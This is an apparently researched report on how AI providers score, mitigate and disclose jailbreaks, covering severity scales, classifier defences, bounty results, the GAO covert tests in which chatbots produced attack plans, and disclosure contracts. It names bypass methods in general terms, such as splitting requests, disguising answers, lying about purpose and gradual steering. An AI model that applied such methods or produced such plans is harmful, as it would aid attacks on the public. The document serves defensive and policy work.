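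Finally, the provider decides how urgently to respond. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock. Its announcement gives no response times for less severe jailbreaks.

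In iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report of 5 December, a security researcher alleges that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots still works and that the company does not answer emails about such problems. The researcher and collaborators from the CERT team at the Software Engineering Institute had described several ways round the safeguards in July. A provider could send anyone who reports a jailbreak a score and a short reason for it, to show that its engineers had graded the report.

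### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a shared scoring system, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Anthropic is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives trusted organisations access to Anthropic's strongest cyber models for defensive work. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that the planned standard would focus on a jailbreak's outcomes and impact, not just on whether one exists.

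The scale covers only cyberattacks. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the assessor judges | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners, public exploit kits or weaker AI models can do as much | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused (scores 4) |
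| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | A single vulnerability (scores 0) | Many different targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it confidential (scores 0) | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be (full score) |

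The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, which Anthropic calls "None" or "Informational". Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines whether the finding is CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each of these levels to be several times more serious than the one below.

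Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. They may raise it, for example, when a narrow jailbreak has led to a single disastrous result, such as the discovery of a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. They may also raise it if no mitigation is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with other unfixed findings.

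Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve skill, but the first concerns skill in hacking and the second concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that takes a prompting specialist two hundred attempts but then greatly speeds up an experienced hacker's work scores high for gain and low for ease. A one-sentence jailbreak that gets a beginner through a textbook attack scores low for gain and high for ease. Unreliable output also lowers the gain. If a model lists fifty supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker may still need an expert to pick them out.

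Adding the scores can produce odd rankings. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that scores 1 for capability gain and 4 on each of the other three axes totals 13, while one that scores 4 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others totals 10. The jailbreak that barely helps attackers outranks the one that speeds up experts, unless the assessor uses the power to raise a level. That ranking may be right if thousands of people are copying the first jailbreak from a forum, but it is harder to defend if the second could help an expert shut down a hospital.

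The discoverability axis makes the score depend partly on the finder's behaviour. A jailbreak scores zero on this axis while a trusted finder keeps it confidential, and the maximum once someone posts it online. That makes sense for forecasting harm, but if a provider sets its deadlines by the score, careful finders will wait longer for a fix than careless ones. The provider could avoid this by also calculating the score as if the jailbreak had leaked, and planning the fix around that. A leak is a realistic possibility, since the PHP embargo broke two days before the planned release.

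### How a score changes over time

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run code on other people's servers. If someone had used a jailbroken model to find the flaw that month, the jailbreak would have rated as severe, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it. The same finding today would rate CJS-0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. The flaw's CVSS score was 10.0 in 2021 and is still 10.0, because CVSS measures what a flaw allows, not what a new discovery of it adds.

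AI models can shift this baseline within months. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). A jailbreak that unlocks something only the best closed models can do may therefore add almost no capability about half a year later.

One recent case moved slightly faster. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also had strong abilities of this kind. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the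 time.

This gives providers an incentive to delay. If a company ignores a serious report for six months, the report may be rated minor by then, even though no engineer has fixed anything. A provider could remove this incentive by recording the score on the day the report arrives and judging its own response against that score.

A lower score doesn't always mean that the public is safer. Log4Shell became less dangerous largely because defenders learned to detect and patch it. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes this hopeful outcome, where an advanced capability becomes "commonplace defensive practice". But when an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, attackers can get the same help from copies that nobody can patch, and defenders may be no better prepared. The jailbreak's score falls because blocking it on the closed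 model now achieves less, but the danger may have grown, so even a jailbreak scored CJS-0 isn't necessarily harmless.

A jailbreak's score can also rise when it works on a stronger model, so engineers should keep old reports, including those they scored zero, and retest the jailbreaks on each new model.

### How other schemes rank jailbreaks

CNAS proposed four axes for rating jailbreaks a few days before Anthropic outlined its scheme. Universality is the range of requests the jailbreak works on, from a single prompt to several unrelated fields. Depth is whether it works for one message, a longer conversation, or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the released material is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or repeat the jailbreak, and a published prompt counts for more than a published description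 of the technique.

Universality resembles Anthropic's breadth, unlocks resembles capability gain, and diffusion resembles discoverability. Depth has no direct counterpart on Anthropic's scale. It is a useful addition because a jailbreak that stops working after one answer can still leak a dangerous fact, but an attacker who wants an agent to move through a company's network for hours needs one that lasts.

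0DIN, the broker that buys jailbreaks, also scores them from 0 to 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* explains that the score reflects how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects, how easily it adapts to different subjects, and how dangerous the results are. These scores can rank two jailbreaks in the opposite order from Anthropic's ranking.

| | Common prompt | Specialist prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Works on | Chatbots from six companies | One new model |
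| Unblocks | Requests on many subjects, including hacking | One family of hacking tasks |
| Output | Dangerous, but weaker models give it without a jailbreak | Expert-level and available nowhere else |
| Anthropic's draft | CJS-0, because capability gain is zero | Top marks for capability gain |
| 0DIN's criteria | Strong on all three | Strong only on danger |

The specialist prompt ranks higher on Anthropic's scale, and the common prompt would almost certainly rank higher on 0DIN's. Each ranking suits its purpose. A company that uses six vendors' chatbots wants to know how many of them a jailbreak works on, while a government worried about cyberattacks wants to know what it lets criminals do that they couldn't do before.

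Neither score reflects what the jailbroken system is connected to. Microsoft said in 2024 that the severity of a jailbreak follows from its consequences. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes a related criticism of Anthropic's four criteria, arguing that the same jailbreak is a completely different risk in a customer-service chatbot and in a model that can act on a company's live systems. The provider often can't see those connections, so it can't include them in a single number. If the library let its chatbot cancel loans and email borrowers, its own staff would have to work out what a jailbreak could do.

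Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which software flaws to fix by CVSS severity score alone was no better than choosing at random. CVSS leaves out whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. CISA has stopped basing federal agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS scores and uses a broader decision procedure. The separate Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need data on misuse, most of which AI providers hold.

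The industry hasn't settled on one scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a CVSS-style rating. It grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which overlap heavily with Anthropic's axes.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber suggests it would be better for an organisation outside the AI companies to own the standard. It proposes OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, which is developing a scoring system for AI flaws in general. The newsletter's author has an interest in this recommendation as a founding member of that project, but it is reasonable to worry about companies owning the scale that rates their own products. For now, anyone who quotes a jailbreak score should name the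 scheme and version it came from.

### Who should do the grading

Under most current arrangements, a provider's own staff grade the reports it receives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this encourages low scores, because companies like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim. They also say that a jailbreak in one company's top class might get a very low rating at another. In the experience of Gleave's FAR.AI, developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity and set the timetable for fixes themselves.

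Self-grading is common in software too. PHP's maintainers published their own score of 9.2 for one of the October flaws. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* says that when the company finds a flaw in someone else's program and disagrees with the maintainer about its severity, it generally defers to the maintainer. It makes exceptions, for example when it has credible evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw. But outsiders can check a software score, because the CVSS formula is public and, for open-source programs like PHP, so is the repaired code. They usually can't check a jailbreak score, because the prompt and output behind it usually stay private.

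Anthropic's floor only partly addresses this. Its staff can't lower the calculated level, but they choose the scores that go into it, and a zero for capability gain determines the result regardless of the other scores. The result can therefore depend on which tools they use for comparison.

#### Unpublished rubrics for CBRN

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic both grade CBRN jailbreaks submitted to their bounties against rubrics that finders can't see. Anthropic publishes its definition of a universal jailbreak, but finders can't tell from it how complete or accurate an answer must be.

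Some secrecy is justified because a full marking scheme for answers about biological weapons would reveal which details make an answer useful. Finders who knew the test questions could also tailor their jailbreaks to them. Providers could avoid most of these problems by publishing the criteria without the questions or model answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for enough detail to let a domain expert judge whether a submission qualifies as severe. 0DIN already publishes a pass mark, accepting a jailbreak for its bounty if the output scores at least 70% on an automated test for anthrax weaponisation content. Finders therefore know what score they need, though the pass mark doesn't prove that the test measures real danger.

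#### When every model has the same weakness

Comparing a jailbreak with weaker models can also excuse a weakness that many models share. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. (Less than a week later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got cyberattack help from GPT-5.6 Sol, so holding in one test is no guarantee.)

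If a jailbroken Grok counts as an existing tool, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that gives an attacker nothing beyond what Grok does has zero capability gain. That fairly describes the attacker's options, but it makes the weakest safeguards in the industry the standard for the rest.

The reasoning becomes circular when one jailbreak works on several models. Suppose the reader's paragraph makes both Quill and Inkpot explain a dangerous hacking method that no other tool provides. Quill's provider sees that Inkpot gives the same answer, so it records zero gain. Inkpot's provider does the same with Quill, and neither fixes the jailbreak. It is better to measure the gain against what an attacker could do if every affected provider blocked the jailbreak. The gain is then large, and both companies have to act.

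Anthropic's draft leaves open whether a rival's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for safeguards, consisting only of defences that some developers already use. A provider that fell below this standard could not use another company's failure as an excuse.

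#### Appeals and outside graders

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that a finder who disputes a grade could appeal to an independent expert. If the provider overrode the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the override would appear in published statistics, to expose habitual under-grading. In the longer term, they want an outside clearinghouse to grade every report against one rubric. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) had already recommended a central organisation to sort reports and send them to the affected companies.

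CNAS proposes that the US government assess jailbreaks itself, through the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) recommends combining companies' own evaluations with independent and government testing, and increasing outside scrutiny as the risk grows. This recommendation mainly concerns models rather than individual jailbreaks. Applied to jailbreaks, it would leave minor reports with the provider and send potentially severe ones to an outside grader.

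Companies may not adopt such checks unprompted. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

Outside grading also has drawbacks. Graders need to see the prompt and at least some of the dangerous output, and each extra reader could leak them. Few people are qualified to judge an answer about biological weapons. Outside graders may also be only partly independent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would pay finders with money from participating companies, and a government grader may have political reasons to exaggerate or downplay a danger.

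A right of appeal is the easiest of these proposals to adopt, because a provider can offer it without waiting for a new institution. It also needn't delay a fix if the provider acts on the higher of the two scores until the expert decides.

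## Making a jailbreak harder to reproduce

Once a provider has decided how urgent a jailbreak is, its engineers try to stop people from using it. The result is often called a patch, although a jailbreak has no faulty line of code to remove. A mitigation usually only lowers the share of attempts that succeed, say from nine in ten to one in a hundred. A provider that announces a fix should therefore report a success rate and say which prompts it tested.

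### What a provider can change

The table lists seven measures, roughly from the lightest to the most drastic. A provider can combine them, and in an emergency it may start with the most drastic. The speeds are rough estimates, because providers rarely publish how long their fixes take.

| Measure | Speed | Reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the known wording | Hours | The reported prompt and near copies | Small, but rewording defeats it |
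| Train a safety classifier on the example and variants | Days to weeks | Similar jailbreaks, including some that nobody has reported | Blocks more harmless requests |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Every service that runs the new version | Expensive, and may change unrelated behaviour |
| Send blocked requests to a weaker model | Hours, once the system exists | Whatever the classifier catches | Worse answers for harmless users |
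| Limit or verify access | Days to months | Everyone without approval | Shuts out some legitimate users |
| Ban accounts | Minutes | One account at a time | Mistaken bans, and attackers can open new accounts |
| Withdraw the model | Minutes to hours | Every user | Everyone loses the service |

Blocking the known wording is the nearest thing to a quick patch. Quill's provider, for example, could start rejecting messages that contain the reader's paragraph the day her report arrives. Anyone who changed a few words might still get past the filter, so this is mainly useful when a prompt has leaked and thousands of people are pasting the same text.

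Engineers can catch the reworded versions by training a safety classifier on the reported example and variants of it. A language model rewrites the jailbreak in many ways and attaches it to different forbidden requests. Engineers also add harmless requests that look similar, so that the classifier learns the difference. Peng and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Response* (2024). From a few examples of each jailbreak technique, they generated more and checked whether defences built from them stopped new attacks of the same kind. A classifier trained on the generated examples did best, and it also stopped many attacks that differed from those examples. This was early evidence from a benchmark, though, and an attacker on a live service can see which prompts fail and change them. The method is reasonably quick in practice. Anthropic had an extra classifier ready for Fable 5 about three weeks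 after the model's release.

Retraining teaches the model to refuse, which gives some protection even when a prompt gets past the classifiers. It is also the slowest technical fix. New training can change how the model answers unrelated questions, so engineers have to repeat tests the old version passed. A provider may reasonably rely on a classifier until its next model is ready.

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Someone with a harmless debugging question still gets an answer, while an attacker gets only the weaker model's help. This makes mistaken blocks less disruptive, so the provider can block more requests, but it doesn't help with prompts that the classifiers miss.

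A hospital's security team and a thief may ask for help breaking into the same system in the same words, so no classifier can tell them apart by reading the prompt. Access rules address this problem by limiting who can get such help. Anthropic expects to keep blocking high-risk security work in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit that work to people it knows to be legitimate. It offers Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to approved organisations. A large bank can get approval more easily than a student or a volunteer maintainer can, and criminals gain a reason to steal approved accounts.

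Banning a user leaves the jailbreak in place, so the next person who finds the prompt can still use it. Withdrawing the model stops everyone from using the jailbreak. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users in June 2026, after a US government order, and restored it 19 days later.

### The safety margin

A classifier in effect estimates how dangerous each request looks, and the provider chooses the level at which blocking starts. Anthropic deliberately sets that level low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra range of blocked requests a safety margin.

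Suppose the library's classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be asking for an ending. A plain request for the murderer's name scores 95. A reader who asks whether the dog survives, because she can't bear books where the dog dies, scores 60. If the library blocks requests that score 80 or higher, she gets her answer, but so does someone whose jailbreak disguises the murderer question enough to lower its score to 65. If the library lowers the threshold to 50, the classifier blocks both questions.

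The margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve. If a jailbreak disguises requests only slightly, the ones that get through will be those near the blocking level, which are probably harmless anyway. An attacker has to disguise dangerous requests much better to get them through.

Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The larger margin causes more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks by mistake. Some affect important work. The Next Web reported that Claude had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during an outbreak of hantavirus, a group of viruses that people usually catch from rodents.

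#### Illustration: 10 million harmless requests

Suppose people send a provider 10 million harmless requests in a day and its classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of them.

10,000,000 × 0.005 = 50,000

Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request from each of 50,000 people in a day. If another 100 requests are dangerous and the classifier catches 99 of them, it has blocked 50,099 requests, of which about one in 500 was dangerous. A single block is therefore weak evidence against a user, and a provider that banned people after one block would mostly ban innocent people.

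These numbers are invented, and a good classifier can do better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newest classifier for CBRN requests flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic. At that rate, the 50,000 would fall to at most 5,000. Anthropic gave no comparable figure when it described Fable 5's wider margin for cyber requests. That margin probably affects a larger share of programmers.

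### How repeated tries change the odds

Blocking 99% of attempts sounds close to complete protection. For an attacker who can keep trying, it may be fairly weak.

#### Illustration: 100 tries against a 99% block

Suppose a classifier has a 99% chance of blocking each jailbreak attempt, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. If someone makes 100 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

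1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. With 300 tries, the chance rises to about 95%.

Real attempts are not independent. A classifier that has blocked a prompt once will probably block it again, so pasting the same prompt 100 times has less than a 63% chance of working. The 99% may also be an average over very different prompts. If 99 wordings never work and one always does, anyone who has the working one succeeds on the first try. Skilled attackers also learn from refusals, so their chances may improve with each attempt.

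Account monitoring lowers an attacker's chance of success by limiting the number of tries. If each request has a 1% chance of getting through and the provider closes an account after ten blocked requests, the chance that the account gets anything through before then is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With ten accounts, the attacker's chance rises to about 63%. Bans are therefore more effective when it is hard to open another account, which is one reason to combine them with identity checks.

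Monitoring can also catch misuse that a classifier misses. Anthropic reviews past use for patterns of misuse, so it may notice an attacker whose requests each looked harmless on their own. But it can't take back an answer that the attacker has already copied.

### How well classifiers have held up

The most detailed public tests are Anthropic's tests of its own product. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company offered a bounty on HackerOne for a universal CBRN jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. The results were promising, but the prototype they attacked refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later improved version refused 0.38% of real traffic and needed about 23% more computing, which Cunningham and colleagues still considered an obstacle to wide use.

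Further testing found that attackers could get past these classifiers by scattering a forbidden request among harmless-looking pieces or by having the model disguise its answer. One classifier read the request and another read the answer, but neither compared the two. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a classifier that reads them together. This mitigation targets the cause of a whole class of jailbreaks, whereas a filter for known wording would have stopped only the prompts already seen.

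The finished system has two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by checking the model's internal activity, which takes very little computing. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger, slower classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide what to block. The system adds about 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation did.

To test it, participants made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours to find one technique that would get the model to answer eight CBRN questions. The researchers counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Participants found one such vulnerability after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a technique that got the model to answer all eight at that level.

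The previous generation had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, or about one in 53,000. The new system had one in 198,000, a rate nearly four times lower. If it were no better than the old one, 198,000 attempts would turn up between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is probably stronger, but a single case is too little evidence to tell by how much. The reduction in the computing it needs is much more certain.

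Cunningham and colleagues also disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in an earlier two-stage version, though it took substantial effort and automated tools. A clean bounty result is therefore better evidence of what the participants could do than of what a well-equipped attacker could do.

Classifiers can reduce the harm even when an attack gets through, because attackers may get worse answers if they have to use heavier disguises. Researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions using two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Its score fell from 74% without the attacks to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could also find disguises that do less damage.

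The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, The Decoder reported. These included tasks in which the model worked as an agent over many steps, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't confirm that the final version worked because the version it received was misconfigured.

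The six hours and Anthropic's 30 hours are not a fair comparison of the companies, because one test covered hacking, the other covered CBRN weapons, and the institute's testers were specialists.

A better way to judge progress is to have the same kind of tester attack successive models. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that, by December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's testers had broken every leading model they tried, but the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models over six months. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which is probably the same comparison. Davies found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks, and attributed the gains to engineering work on safeguards. A provider therefore can't count on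 its next model being safer just because it is more capable. Automated search has also made jailbreaks easier to discover, so a defence that takes a human expert seven hours to break may take an attacker much less time.

### The US government's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested what a persistent subscriber could get from the public chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in November, describes these tests from the previous spring.

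Investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. They tested each chatbot once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), describes more of the method. The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prepared prompts from published research, which failed on all four chatbots, then improvised follow-ups using common bypass techniques. They planned to give up after 24 working hours without a usable plan, but got one from each chatbot in under 12.

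GAO checked parts of the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. It concluded that each plan contained enough information for someone to carry out an attack. It did not build a device and could not verify every step. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reported that the plans also contained mistakes. One had roads in the wrong places, and high walls would have blocked the view in another.

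All four companies' safeguards were triggered at some point, refusing requests, removing text or suspending the account. One company locked the investigators' account only after its chatbot had given them the information, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, Brinsa wrote, and GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors.

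In reply, Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI said the investigators had used a paid US account, which it considers lower-risk and moderates differently. By Brinsa's account, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy. All four said their safeguards had improved since the tests.

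OpenAI's count of three in 325, just under 1%, is compatible with GAO's finding, because a few bad answers may be enough. An attacker can also build a plan from answers that each look acceptable. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company told GAO about a third of the responses were harmless, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less dangerous. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the investigators had still got what they wanted. A provider that checks its safeguards only one answer at a time could miss such failures, so it should also grade whole conversations.

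The companies also objected, fairly, that GAO had no control group to show whether someone could find the same material with a search engine. GAO says that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Without a control group, the time saved is only an estimate. The tests show that the safeguards failed to stop the investigators, but they don't measure how much the chatbots would have helped a real attacker.

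Readers can't use GAO's tests to rank the companies, because GAO ran one test on each chatbot, used different scenarios and did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan. The tests also don't show whether the later improvements worked. Someone would have to repeat them on the current versions to find out.

### Checking that a mitigation works

The first check is to rerun the original jailbreak with the same settings and requests as in the finder's report. Engineers need more tries than the finder did, because they are trying to show that something rarely happens. The reader's paragraph worked on Quill 18 times in 20. Even if it fails 20 times in a row after the fix, it may still work sometimes, since a jailbreak with a 14% success rate would fail every try in about 5% of such tests. Ruling out a 1% success rate with the same confidence takes about 300 failures in a row.

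Next, the engineers should try variants of the jailbreak. They need to keep some out of the classifier's training data, because a classifier usually does better on examples it has already seen. The finder can help, since she knows which changes kept the jailbreak working and which broke it. Anthropic said that its new classifier for Fable 5 blocked over 99% of attempts with the technique in the Amazon report, but that figure doesn't show how well the classifier blocks other techniques.

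Variants should include translations, because a classifier that stops a prompt in English may let a Greek version through. They should also include conversations that spread the request over several messages. The engineers should repeat the tests in the public app and through the API, using exactly the version that customers get. A configuration problem prevented the UK institute from confirming a fix for GPT-5.5.

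Engineers also have to measure false positives. They can write a set of harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones, such as questions about a novel's themes or its author, and count how many the classifier blocks. They can also run the new classifier on real traffic and record what it would have blocked. Anthropic tested its CBRN system this way for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone still has to read a sample of the flagged requests, because some may be dangerous.

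A low overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A false positive rate of 0.05% across all users may be tolerable, but it would be a serious fault if most of the wrongly blocked requests came from biologists. Providers should measure the rate separately for people whose work most resembles misuse.

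A mitigation can also stop working later, for example when an engineer narrows the safety margin to help programmers. The provider should rerun old prompts and their variants before every change to the classifiers and on each new model. It should tell the finder the result as a count, such as 2 successes in 300 tries, and name the version it tested.

### Open-weight models and misuse that moves elsewhere

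Few of these measures work for open-weight models, because the maker can't add a classifier to a downloaded copy, ban its user or switch it off. The maker can release a safer version, but a criminal has no reason to install it. Retraining a model to refuse harmful requests also gives limited protection, because a user can train a downloaded copy to comply. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

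After an open-weight model is released, its maker can no longer prevent a jailbreak in every copy. The maker can still protect any chatbot it runs itself, and other companies that host the model can add their own classifiers, but these steps don't affect private copies.

Fixing a closed model also has limits, because attackers can switch to a less resistant one. The Next Web reported that Cisco researchers tested 15 models from five companies by gradually steering conversations towards biological weapons. Their success rate ranged from 8% to 88%, depending on the model.

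A provider can't easily tell from its logs whether attackers have given up or moved to another company, because they disappear from the logs either way. A fall in misuse on one service may therefore mean less harm overall, or the same harm somewhere else.

The fix helps most when the jailbreak's capability gain is high, because attackers who switch to another model then lose some of that capability. If a less protected model is just as capable, the fix may delay them by only an afternoon. It can still be worth making, since some people won't bother to switch and others will make mistakes that another company notices.

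Harmless users may switch to other models too. A security team whose requests Fable 5 keeps blocking might use an open-weight model for its routine work instead. Anthropic would then lose a customer because of the wider safety margin, and the team's work would be no safer.

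## When to publish a jailbreak and whom else to tell

After reporting a jailbreak, the finder has to decide what to make public, when, and who else needs to know first. For software flaws, an embargo settles most of these questions. Embargoes work less well for jailbreaks because a provider can rarely say that a jailbreak is completely fixed, and the same prompt may still work on a competitor's model.

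### The finder's choices

A finder can combine the choices below, for example by telling other providers now and publishing a general account later.

| Choice | What it gains | Whom it endangers | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing in public | Attackers learn nothing from the finder | The public, if the provider does nothing | While engineers are working on a fix, or if even a general account would give the method away |
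| Publish a general account after a fix | Outsiders can judge the provider, and other companies can check their own models | People whom a still-vulnerable model could help someone harm | Usually, once variants of the prompt fail or the provider has had a reasonable time |
| Publish the full method | Anyone can repeat the test | Anyone whom the unblocked answers could hurt | When the answers are mild, or the prompt is already circulating widely |
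| Tell other providers and government during the embargo | Every affected company can start work at once | The same people, if a recipient leaks the prompt | Nearly always for affected providers, and for government when the harm could be severe |

In *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, Barton-Cooper (2026) gives a general account of a universal jailbreak that he discovered by accident in September 2025 while building tools for safety research. He began telling the affected providers that month and published more than ten months later. By then some had fixed the problem, while others had released new models without addressing it. He named the 23 models he had tested and gave their results but kept the prompt private. Safety institutes and affected companies can ask for a fuller account.

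He reasoned that a general description of the prompt would teach attackers little, because every technique in it was already in the research literature. He was less sure about naming the vulnerable models, because naming them gives companies a reason to improve but also shows attackers where to start. Publishing seems justified after ten months of private reports. Readers have to take much of the account on trust, although an expert biologist at SecureBio reviewed some of the biological answers from Gemini and Grok. The expert found errors and gaps, but also extensive, usable detail on high-risk topics.

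The account also covers what happened after Barton-Cooper reported his jailbreak to xAI in October 2025 and the company stayed silent. Grok 4 was among the models that his prompt broke most reliably that autumn. In later tests, the prompt fully worked on only 20 of 179 requests to Grok 4, and Grok 4.5 gave a single, partly complete harmful answer. Barton-Cooper thinks xAI may have fixed this particular jailbreak, but the company hasn't confirmed that.

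### What the bounty contracts forbid

A finder who joins a bounty may give up most of these choices. In July 2026 OpenAI replaced the separate campaigns of its biological bounty with an ongoing private programme. It doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 and still required participants to sign an NDA (OpenAI, *Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Under the terms of the earlier GPT-5.5 round, all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*).

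Participants in Anthropic's biological bounty may say that the programme exists and that they take part, but they may not disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without express consent. This obligation has no stated end, whereas a software embargo normally ends when the fix comes out. Anthropic may use, share or publish participants' submissions indefinitely, so it could tell a competitor about a jailbreak that the person who discovered it could not share without consent.

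| Programme | NDA | Can the finder publish? | Can the finder tell other providers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological bounty | Yes | Not under the GPT-5.5 terms | No stated permission |
| Anthropic, biological bounty | Yes | Only with express consent, even after a fix | No stated permission |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | No | Yes, after agreeing the timing | Yes |
| Anthropic, ordinary security flaws | None for the public policy | Yes, after agreeing the timing | Yes |

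Anthropic's terms for ordinary security flaws are far more open. Anthropic supports the finder's right to publish and says it "will never attempt to restrict" reports of similar flaws to other services. But in its public security bounty, Anthropic asks finders to wait for written confirmation before telling anyone else about a flaw in its own systems.

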